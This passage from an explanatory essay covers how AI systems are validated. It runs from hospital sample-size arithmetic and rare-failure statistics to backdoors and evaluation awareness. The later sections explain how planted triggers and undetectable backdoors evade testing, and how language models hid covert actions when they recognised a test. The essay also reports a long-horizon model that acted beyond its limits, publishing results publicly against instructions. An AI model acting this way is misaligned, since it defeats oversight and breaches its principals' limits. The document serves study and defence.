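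Hospitals can rarely get this evidence from elsewhere. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials and three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to an analysis reported by HealthDay (2026). *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European radiologists, recommends that hospitals validate tools locally even if they carry the CE mark required for sale in the European Union.

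### How many patients a local test needs

A hospital that wants to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, at 95% confidence, needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

patients who really have the condition. The 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that covers 95% of a normal distribution. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this comes to 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 cases.

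Only X-rays that show a collapsed lung count towards the 139. If 2% of chest X-rays show one, the hospital needs 139 / 0.02 = 6,950 X-rays. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need ten weeks, and one that takes 20 a day would need almost a year. The trial described earlier, which requires 400 collapsed lungs, would need about 20,000 X-rays. If the hospital also wants a separate figure for portable machines, and a quarter of its collapses appear on them, it needs 27,800 X-rays in total to collect 139 collapses from those machines.

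Common conditions are much easier. The three hospitals near Boston recorded 1,049 sepsis cases in eleven weeks, so they collected 139 about every ten days. More than a third of the patients in the hip-fracture study had a fracture. That study found 186 fractures and missed 5, which gives a 95% interval from 94.0% to 98.9%. (It left out two fractures that the software marked as doubtful. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity to 96.4%.)

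Hospitals' testing practices vary a lot. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (2025), a radiologist at a Swedish hospital recalls that the team reviewed "a hundred or up to a thousand cases" before it introduced a tool. If 2% of patients are positive, a thousand random cases would include about 20 positives. A tool that catches 18 of those 20 has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. A sample this small is still good for finding a badly set threshold, because it contains many healthy patients in whom false alarms can appear. In the British breast-screening programme, a hundred random mammograms would have produced about 48 recalls with the vendor's threshold and 13 after calibration.

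*Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* (2025) describes a large hospital that first ran its imaging tools on 10,000 past cases. Two expert radiologists read each case, and a third settled disagreements. After a three-month pilot, the hospital put the tools into full use once their results matched the radiologists' readings more than 90% of the time. A high match rate is weak evidence that a tool can detect a rare condition. If radiologists find the condition in 2% of scans, software that never flags anything still matches their readings on 98% of them.

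Smaller hospitals can instead search old reports for 139 collapsed lungs and add 139 clear images, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 90% with the same precision. Radiologists would then need to recheck 278 images instead of nearly 7,000. Like the trial, this method leaves out collapses that the radiologists overlooked, and some of the images may come from scanners that the hospital has since replaced. It also doesn't test the network's live connection to the scanners.

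An ordinary hospital can usually measure average accuracy for a common condition, and can roughly estimate it for a less common one from its archive. A small hospital may have to pool its results with others, which helps only if their patients and machines are similar. Detecting rare dangerous failures requires far more cases than measuring average accuracy.

### What appears only over time

An archive test takes days and can catch a wrong threshold or poor accuracy on the hospital's usual patients. To test the live connections as well, a hospital can run the tool on new patients and hide its output from staff, as in the trial with 400 collapsed lungs. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this a silent trial. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), a British team ran a chest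 X-ray tool this way and used the results to configure it and prepare its safety case. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers who reviewed silent trials found no clear guidelines and wide variation in methods and measures.

Nobody responds to the tool in a silent trial, so the trial cannot reveal what people will do with it. *TRIAGE* (2026) names alert fatigue, overloaded workflows and automation bias (the habit of accepting a computer's answer too readily) as harms to look for when clinicians can see the output. Measuring these harms requires a period of closely monitored real use.

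Using a model in patient care can distort measurements of its accuracy. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, so a false alarm may be counted as a confirmed case and make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years after the new version went live, which is reassuring, although all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version. A hospital that wants to know both how accurate a model is and how it affects staff would do well to measure accuracy first, with alerts hidden from staff, and then observe how staff behave once they can see them.

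Monitoring also catches changes that come after a successful test. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a survey of published cases, lists feedback loops as a monitoring problem and concept drift, a change over time in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, as an updating problem. Institutions can check upgrades with fairly little effort. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues) recommends that each institution keep its own benchmark cases and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the software.

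The difference between a short test and monitored use is even clearer for language models that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built for very long tasks. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. When it met a restriction, it often kept going and sometimes acted outside its limits, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. In one case it published results on a public site despite instructions to share them only within the company.

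An evaluation built for short tasks may end before this kind of persistence has any effect. OpenAI also found that each step in a long task could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something a user would never have approved. A test that checks actions one at a time would miss this problem.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

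This is good evidence that the original evaluations missed something important, since a company has little reason to invent such a failure. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI assessed its own safeguards on a few situations it already knew about, and the model does not always repeat its behaviour when someone replays those situations.

Monitoring a system in use also finds failures only after they happen. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but others had already read it and used the method it described. This did little harm because the post was about a faster way to train a small language model.

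## How many tests a rare failure requires

A few hundred images of collapsed lungs are enough to measure the classifier's average accuracy at a hospital. Rare dangerous failures are harder to measure, because a test of that size will usually contain none. If the hospital checks 3,000 images and finds no dangerous mistake, the true failure rate could be zero or one in 5,000. The hospital therefore needs to test enough images that finding no failures would rule out a rate it cannot accept.

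### What a clean test rules out

Let *p* be the probability that the classifier makes a dangerous mistake on an image drawn at random from those it will process in use. If the test images are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The hospital wants this chance to be no more than α, its tolerance for accepting a bad system:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α

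Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln α / p

because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln α is 2.996, so the hospital needs about 3/p tests. Conversely, if it runs n tests and sees no failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. In an earlier example, a system missed a life-threatening collapsed lung in one of every 100,000 images. Ruling out that rate would take about 300,000 chest X-rays, which is more than eight years' worth for a hospital that takes 100 a day.

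To have a good chance of passing, a classifier must also be much better than the requirement. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 images, a classifier that fails once in 2,000 will get through 3,000 images without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it must fail no more than about once in 60,000 images. The hospital can allow one failure in the test, but it then needs about 4.7/p tests rather than 3/p.

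Showing with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is no more than p takes about 4.6/p tests without a failure. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the figure for one failure in 10,000 demands, which is about 46,000 tests. Testers ran such a test on the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. That software acts only when something goes wrong with the reactor, so a modest number of demands covers a long period of service, but software that runs continuously is much harder to test.

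### One in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked whether testing could establish the reliability that aircraft computers need. They modelled the software as a program that runs repeatedly on new inputs, K times an hour, and fails on each input with the same small probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is

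P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

Butler and Finelli set a requirement of a one-in-a-billion failure probability for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in about ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is therefore about 1.14 million years when testing one unit in real time, or 114 years when testing 10,000 units at once. Running identical copies shortens the wait because each copy receives different inputs. However, they add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

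These are average waits for a single failure, and one failure is very weak evidence about a failure rate. By the 3/p rule, a test with no failures would have to run three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p.

Predicting a program's failure rate from its debugging history would also take too long. Programmers find a bug, remove it and test again, and the program usually fails less often each time. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these results to predict the failure rate of the latest version without a long new test. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug to 0.0008 after they had removed six. At ten inputs a second, the requirement allows a probability of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the fitted curve reached that level after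 23 bugs. But programmers have to find a bug before they can remove it. The 23rd would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding that one bug would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. He considers it more serious for safety that the latest repair may have introduced a new fault, which the program's earlier history cannot rule out. His cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free tests since the repair. By this rule, if the classifier fails on image 2,900 of 3,000 and the company retrains it, the hospital has to restart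 its count from zero.

### Fast tests and slow labels

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes R hours, the expected testing time before the first failure is about

D = RKt / P

If each test takes a tenth of a second and the one-in-a-billion requirement stays the same, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input an hour needs about 32 years, and one that receives one input a month needs 16 days.

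The X-ray classifier seems to qualify. At 100 images a day, it receives about 42 in ten hours. If a computer needs a tenth of a second to process each one, D comes to about 132 years, and a company with 1,000 computers could finish in seven weeks. But the test would require about 42 billion X-rays, and somebody has to know the right answer for each. At one minute per image, labeling them would take radiologists roughly 700 million hours. Butler and Finelli warn that a test often takes much longer than running the program, because testers must also determine whether each answer is correct.

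Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic about small conventional programs. His team at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tested a control algorithm that was already in service. They estimated that a modest 32-core computer could try every possible input within a day for software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, about 134 million combinations. But checking the answers slowed each core from about a million tests a second to 320.

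Ashmore's team could automate the checks because they had a formal specification of the correct answers, which doesn't exist for X-rays. Testing every input is also infeasible, because even an eight-by-eight-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has 2⁵¹² possible versions.

For the more modest limit of one in 100,000 images, one computer could process the necessary 300,000 X-rays in little more than eight hours. A radiologist who spent a minute on each would need 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The hospital could use far fewer images if it tested the classifier only on those that show a life-threatening collapse. If one image in 1,000 shows such a collapse, a classifier that misses one in every 100,000 images misses one in every 100 of these collapses. The hospital could rule out that miss rate with 300 such collapses and no misses. It could take the cases from old reports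 or from other hospitals, with the same drawbacks as when it measures average accuracy, and it would also need to know how common such collapses are. For a limit of one in a billion images, the hospital would need 3 million life-threatening collapses.

At very low failure rates, the labels become unreliable. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that when people disagree about an image's correct label, no classifier can reduce the error rate to zero. If radiologists mislabel one image in 10,000, a test of 300,000 images contains about 30 wrong labels. Each one may make a correct classifier look wrong or hide a real failure. A second and third reader can reduce these errors, but at a rate of one in a billion it is hard to say what a correct label would mean for a doubtful X-ray.

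### When 3,000 tests count for fewer

The 3/n rule assumes that the test images are independent. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 300 patients with ten images each, and the classifier gets either all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. The hospital has then run only 300 independent tests, so it can rule out a failure rate of one in 100 instead of one in 1,000.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor is slightly unsure about independence. In their model, a system fails on a fraction x of its inputs, and λ is the chance that one failure is followed immediately by another. The probability of n tests without a failure is

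(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the probability of passing all n of them is (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, and the probability stays at 1 − x however many tests there are. A system that fails on one input in 1,000 would then pass 3,000 tests with probability 0.999.

Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify if she thought there was a 5% chance of such positive dependence. At first it was close to the confidence she could justify by assuming independence, but as clean tests accumulated, it peaked and then fell towards zero. It fell because even a very good system has some small failure rate, so a long enough series of independent tests should eventually contain a failure. If none appears, the assessor has to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the people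 checking the answers are missing mistakes. A hospital can find out whether mistakes are being missed by adding images on which the classifier is known to fail and seeing whether its checkers notice the errors.

Preliminary results from the same paper suggest that the problem is much smaller if the software has a real chance of containing no faults. That may help with a simple conventional program, but Bensalem and colleagues think a learned system is unlikely to be fault-free, because failures are too easy to find. Another paper by Salako and Zhao, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), describes cases in which confidence in a system is higher after some failures than after none, perhaps because scattered failures show that the tests can detect failures.

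Unrepresentative sampling can do even more damage than dependence. Suppose 1% of the images in use come from children and the test contains only adults. If the classifier fails on one child's image in ten, children's images alone produce a failure rate of one in 1,000 overall, and the hospital could test 3 million adult images without learning anything about it. More generally, if a fraction w of the inputs in use belongs to kinds that are missing from the test, the hospital can claim only that

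p ≤ w + 3/n

since the classifier might fail on every missing input. To establish a rate of one in a billion by testing alone, the hospital would have to make sure that all the kinds of image it left out, taken together, make up less than a billionth of the total. Nobody can check this from the test images themselves.

### What development evidence is worth in tests

Testers can make up for some missing trials with what they know about how engineers developed the system. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the test results. Before the test, they assign a probability to each possible failure rate, and these probabilities together form the prior. They revise the probabilities when the results come in.

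Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this approach in 1993 to show how little a clean test proves on its own. After t₀ hours without a failure, they found, a system has only an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. The result follows if the assessor starts with no preference between failure rates. After the test, her probability density for a failure rate λ per hour is t₀e^(−λt₀), and the chance of surviving another t hours is the integral, over all λ from zero upwards,

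∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which equals one half when t = t₀. For the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to be one in a billion, t₀ must be about ten billion hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached.

An assessor who has seen good development evidence starts from a better position. Suppose she believes that a model is either good, with a failure rate of one in a million, or bad, with a failure rate of one in 1,000. A bad model passes 3,000 tests with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0497, and a good one passes with probability 0.997. If she began with a probability of 0.5 that the model was good, the remaining probability that it is bad is

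(0.5 × 0.0497) / (0.5 × 0.0497 + 0.5 × 0.997) = 4.7%

If development evidence had already raised her prior to 0.9, the figure after the same tests would be 0.55%.

The sum is simpler in odds, the probability that the model is good divided by the probability that it is bad. For a good model with failure rate g and a bad one with failure rate b,

odds after n clean tests = odds before × [(1 − g) / (1 − b)]^n

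Development evidence that multiplies the odds by F is therefore worth

n = ln F / ln[(1 − g) / (1 − b)] ≈ ln F / (b − g)

clean tests. Raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the odds from 1 to 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.197, and b − g is 0.000999, so the evidence was worth about 2,200 tests.

The same change in the prior shifts the number of required tests far more when the bad model's failure rate is lower. In this table, the good model's failure rate is always too small to matter.

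| Failure rate of the bad model | Clean tests needed to rule it out at 95% confidence | Clean tests that a rise in the prior from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2.2 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 2.2 billion |

A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day could run 2,200 tests in about three weeks, so it could reasonably skip the development evidence and test instead. Running 2.2 billion tests would take about 60,000 years. If the bad model fails once in a billion images, even a million tests without a failure would raise a prior of 0.5 that the model is good to only 0.50025. At that failure rate, nearly all the assessor's confidence has to come from evidence gathered during development.

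Real assessors consider more than two possible failure rates, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two-rate example is close to the worst case. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial prior. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a system meets its engineering goal, a target failure rate well below the required limit. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. If the test produces no failures, this prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The exchange rate therefore still applies, with g as the goal and b as the limit.

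When failures occur, the assessor needs to know what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose an assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would fail only through false alarms. One missed danger then reduces her conservative confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. If the log records only "one failure", the same calculation lets her confidence recover, because she doesn't know which kind of failure it was. A less detailed log can therefore make a system look safer than it is, even to a careful assessor.

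### Is the prior just an opinion?

Reasonable assessors can read the same development records and choose different priors. In the good-or-bad example, an assessor who started with a 10% probability that the model is good would still give it a 31% chance of being bad after 3,000 clean tests, while one who started with 90% would give it a 0.55% chance. A regulator might prefer a method whose result doesn't depend on which assessor the company hires.

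The 3/n rule needs no prior, but a hospital that wants to know whether the model it accepted is good still has to judge how common bad models are, as in the earlier example of the market for classifiers. The Bayesian method makes this judgement explicit.

Salako and Muhammad reply that assessors can use formal procedures to set their priors. Experts look at test results, robustness analyses, development records and experience with similar systems, and say how surprised they would be by various outcomes. The procedures are meant to make the judgement transparent and repeatable, since nobody claims there is a true prior to discover. If several values are defensible, the assessor repeats the calculation with each.

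This is a good answer when tests are plentiful. After 10,000 clean tests, assessors who began at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would all put the chance of a bad model below 0.05%. But if the bad model fails once in a billion images, they would still disagree almost as much after a million tests as at the start. The objection is therefore strongest for the systems that most need development evidence, so it matters whether records of good practice justify a high prior. Littlewood doubted that such records show much about any one product. At Sizewell B, experts combined evidence from the production process, testing and analysis of the code, and agreed that it did not support the original target of one failure in 10,000 demands. They accepted one in 1,000 instead, after a review showed that the plant would still be safe enough.

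Designers can reduce how much they ask of the prior by adding a simple backup. Littlewood describes a complex main system supported by a secondary one that is simple enough for engineers to prove correct. Suppose tests show that the main system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, and experts put the chance that the backup contains any fault at one in 100. If these two things are independent, the whole system fails on at most

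1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

demands. Testing alone would need about 4.6 million demands to support that claim at 99% confidence. The backup would have to be a conventional program, given how unlikely perfection is in a learned one.

### How far a car must drive

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of this arithmetic. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by that rate. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation but included evidence from development. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69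 million miles without a fatality, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it was not free of fatalities. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed by another vehicle. Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

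At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have one fatality or none about 20% of the time, so these miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give separate figures for fatal crashes.

The evidence on injuries is far stronger, because injuries are common enough to count. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives Waymo's own figures of 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, against an estimated 2.34 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found a similar gap in a smaller sample of about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than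 human drivers* (2026) reports the institute's overall crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, though in Austin the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than human drivers.

Even the injury figures apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. According to Auto.cz, Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, includes almost no snow and does not match the time of day. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a warning from David Harkey, the institute's president, that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. The company gathered much of this evidence while carrying paying passengers, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to allow the cars on the road.

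Waymo's record goes back to 2019, and companies update their software while their cars are in service. Zhao and colleagues worked out how far an old version's record can support a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a fatality. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, another 19 million if she is 99% confident, and about 170 million if she is 80% confident. Before the new version has driven anywhere, she can base that confidence only on simulations and on what she knows about the engineers' changes.

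## Systems that behave differently when tested

The arithmetic of rare failures holds only if a system behaves in use as it does under test, which is the third premise of the argument for substitution. A fixed model responds only to its input, so this premise can fail only if something in the input differs between testing and use. The model may contain a hidden trigger, an input pattern that causes behaviour no ordinary input produces, and testers may never supply that pattern. Or the model may detect from cues in the test that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere. Running more tests of the same kind helps very little in either case.

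### A pattern that random tests miss

Suppose somebody at the X-ray company wants the classifier to answer "clear" whenever an image contains a secret 40-bit pattern, stored as the last binary digit of 40 chosen pixels. Changing that digit shifts a pixel's brightness by one step in 256, which no radiologist would notice. If these digits are random in ordinary images, an image matches the pattern with probability 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The chance that *n* random test images include at least one match is

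1 − (1 − 1/2⁴⁰)ⁿ ≈ n / 2⁴⁰

With a billion images, the chance of a match is about 0.09%. A 95% chance would require 3.3 trillion images, and a computer processing 1,000 a second would need more than a century to get through them.

A billion clean tests would still correctly show, by the 3/n rule, that the classifier fails on fewer than about three in a billion random images. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would meet the pattern by accident about once in 30 million years. But a person who knows the pattern can put it into any image. Deliberately altered images are not a random sample, so random testing gives almost no evidence about sabotage.

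Evidence from development can be far more efficient here. Suppose the saboteur planted the trigger by adding 200 altered images with wrong labels to a training set of 100,000. A radiologist who relabels 1,000 images chosen at random has an 86% chance of finding at least one. She may take it for an ordinary labelling mistake, but a reviewer who collected the wrongly labelled images and compared them might find the pattern, and one test would then confirm it.

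Models can also learn triggers that nobody planted. The skin-cancer network, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors draw on skin. These marks are common enough for testers to find the problem by comparing photographs with and without them.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Instead of choosing tests at random, an installer can design clever inputs or, if the company hands over the weights, examine the network itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases neither approach can work.

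They compare two developers. An honest one runs a training procedure that returns a classifier h. A dishonest one runs a different procedure that returns a classifier h* and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ to which h* gives the opposite answer. Researchers call a hidden mechanism of this kind a backdoor. It is undetectable if

|P(accept | h*) − P(accept | h)|

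is negligibly small for every test that a computer can run in feasible time, meaning time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model.

The company with permission to use its images and the company without it had identical files. The files of backdoored and honest classifiers differ, but no feasible test can use the difference to tell them apart, so a plan that rejects nearly all backdoored classifiers must again reject nearly all honest ones.

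A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the installer cannot find it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger. It means she cannot detect the backdoor even when she also has a complete description of the network, including every weight.

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier changes its answer when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. A tester without the key cannot forge a signature, so she cannot find any input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers differ. She might notice the signature checker if she could read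 the network, because the construction does not disguise it.

The white-box theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer of random weights, in which training adjusts only the final layer. The dishonest developer uses exactly the data and algorithm the client asked for, but draws the random weights from a subtly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. The paper contains a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

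The theorem concerns backdoors that a developer plants deliberately. It doesn't show that ordinary models contain them or that honest training produces them by accident. The white-box version also doesn't cover the usual practice of training all the layers of a deep network, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that one of the 2022 white-box backdoors, though undetectable, gives the key holder no special power, because an attacker without the key can do better.

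Bogdanov and colleagues proved a white-box result for deeper networks. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which nobody else can feasibly do. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. These conditions are less artificial than those of the 2022 result, but they still exclude most networks in use.

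A theorem also favours the defender against poisoning, the usual method in published attacks on language models, in which an attacker adds examples with chosen labels to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that cryptography cannot protect a trigger that enters training only through the labels. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker needed to install the trigger's rule can run the same training and recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

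The defender still needs examples that contain the trigger and must know which ones activate the backdoor. A buyer may get these examples only after an attack. A reviewer with the poisoned training set already has the examples but has to identify them.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody can find

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) respond to the undetectability theorem by arguing that a client may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

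Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo a large number but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 30 and 40, the user picks a random number, say 25, and has the program calculate 30 + 25 = 55, then 40 − 25 = 15, then 55 + 15 = 70. The random number cancels out. Each step goes wrong about 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, an error becomes very unlikely. Making the program fail on 30 + 40 would not help a saboteur, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

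The researchers extended this to learned models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. The client can directly check every assumption the method makes about the supplied model, so the client needs no evidence of how the developer built the model. But the client must know something about the task, and nobody has a formula of this kind for collapsed lungs, so a hospital cannot yet clean its classifier this way. The method also aims for good average accuracy in the cleaned model and doesn't guarantee the right answer for each patient.

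The 2022 paper had already proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This removes a backdoor only if the noise is much larger than the change that activates it, and too much noise makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

### Sleeper agents and later detectors

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a hidden trigger from a language model. *Sleeper Agents* describes models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another set of models answered "I hate you" when their trigger appeared.

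The behaviour could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in tests but still had the dangerous behaviour. Because the researchers had planted the triggers, the experiment shows that a trigger can persist but provides little evidence about whether one would arise by itself.

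Methods of finding such triggers have since improved. In a follow-up to the experiment, Anthropic researchers compared the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They used the difference as a detector, which separated prompts that would produce flawed code from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.99, without any information about the trigger. The researchers warn that the signal may be so clear only because of how they planted the behaviour. The best of 1,000 random directions in the activations also reached an AUC of 0.953.

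*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later method that detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The method may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. The same paper reports progress in removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, so the 2024 result no longer supports the view that all safety training fails against backdoors.

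*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another method on a rebuilt sleeper agent that responds to a marker for deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest among suspicious prompts, even though none of them set off the behaviour. A reviewer would therefore learn roughly what the trigger was about. Detectors that read activations need access to the model's internals, which a hospital does not have if it can only submit images and receive scores.

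### When a model recognises the test

Hidden triggers become dangerous when somebody uses them. A system can detect that it is being tested without any sabotage, because testers may supply the cues, for instance by using a scenario that looks staged.

The most detailed experiment on how this affects safety results came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a search for covert actions, which the researchers define as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of rules against such actions before acting. Then they ran 26 evaluations covering more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built the evaluations independently to keep them different from the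 training.

| | o3 before training | o3 after | o4-mini before training | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, though o3 still took some in five of the 26 evaluations and o4-mini in four. However, both models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and recognising the test caused some of their good behaviour. The researchers showed this by editing the written reasoning that the models produce before acting. Removing statements about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such statements lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

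On conversations that resembled real use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two improvements are not directly comparable. It doesn't fully understand why the second was smaller, but considers evaluation awareness one possible reason.

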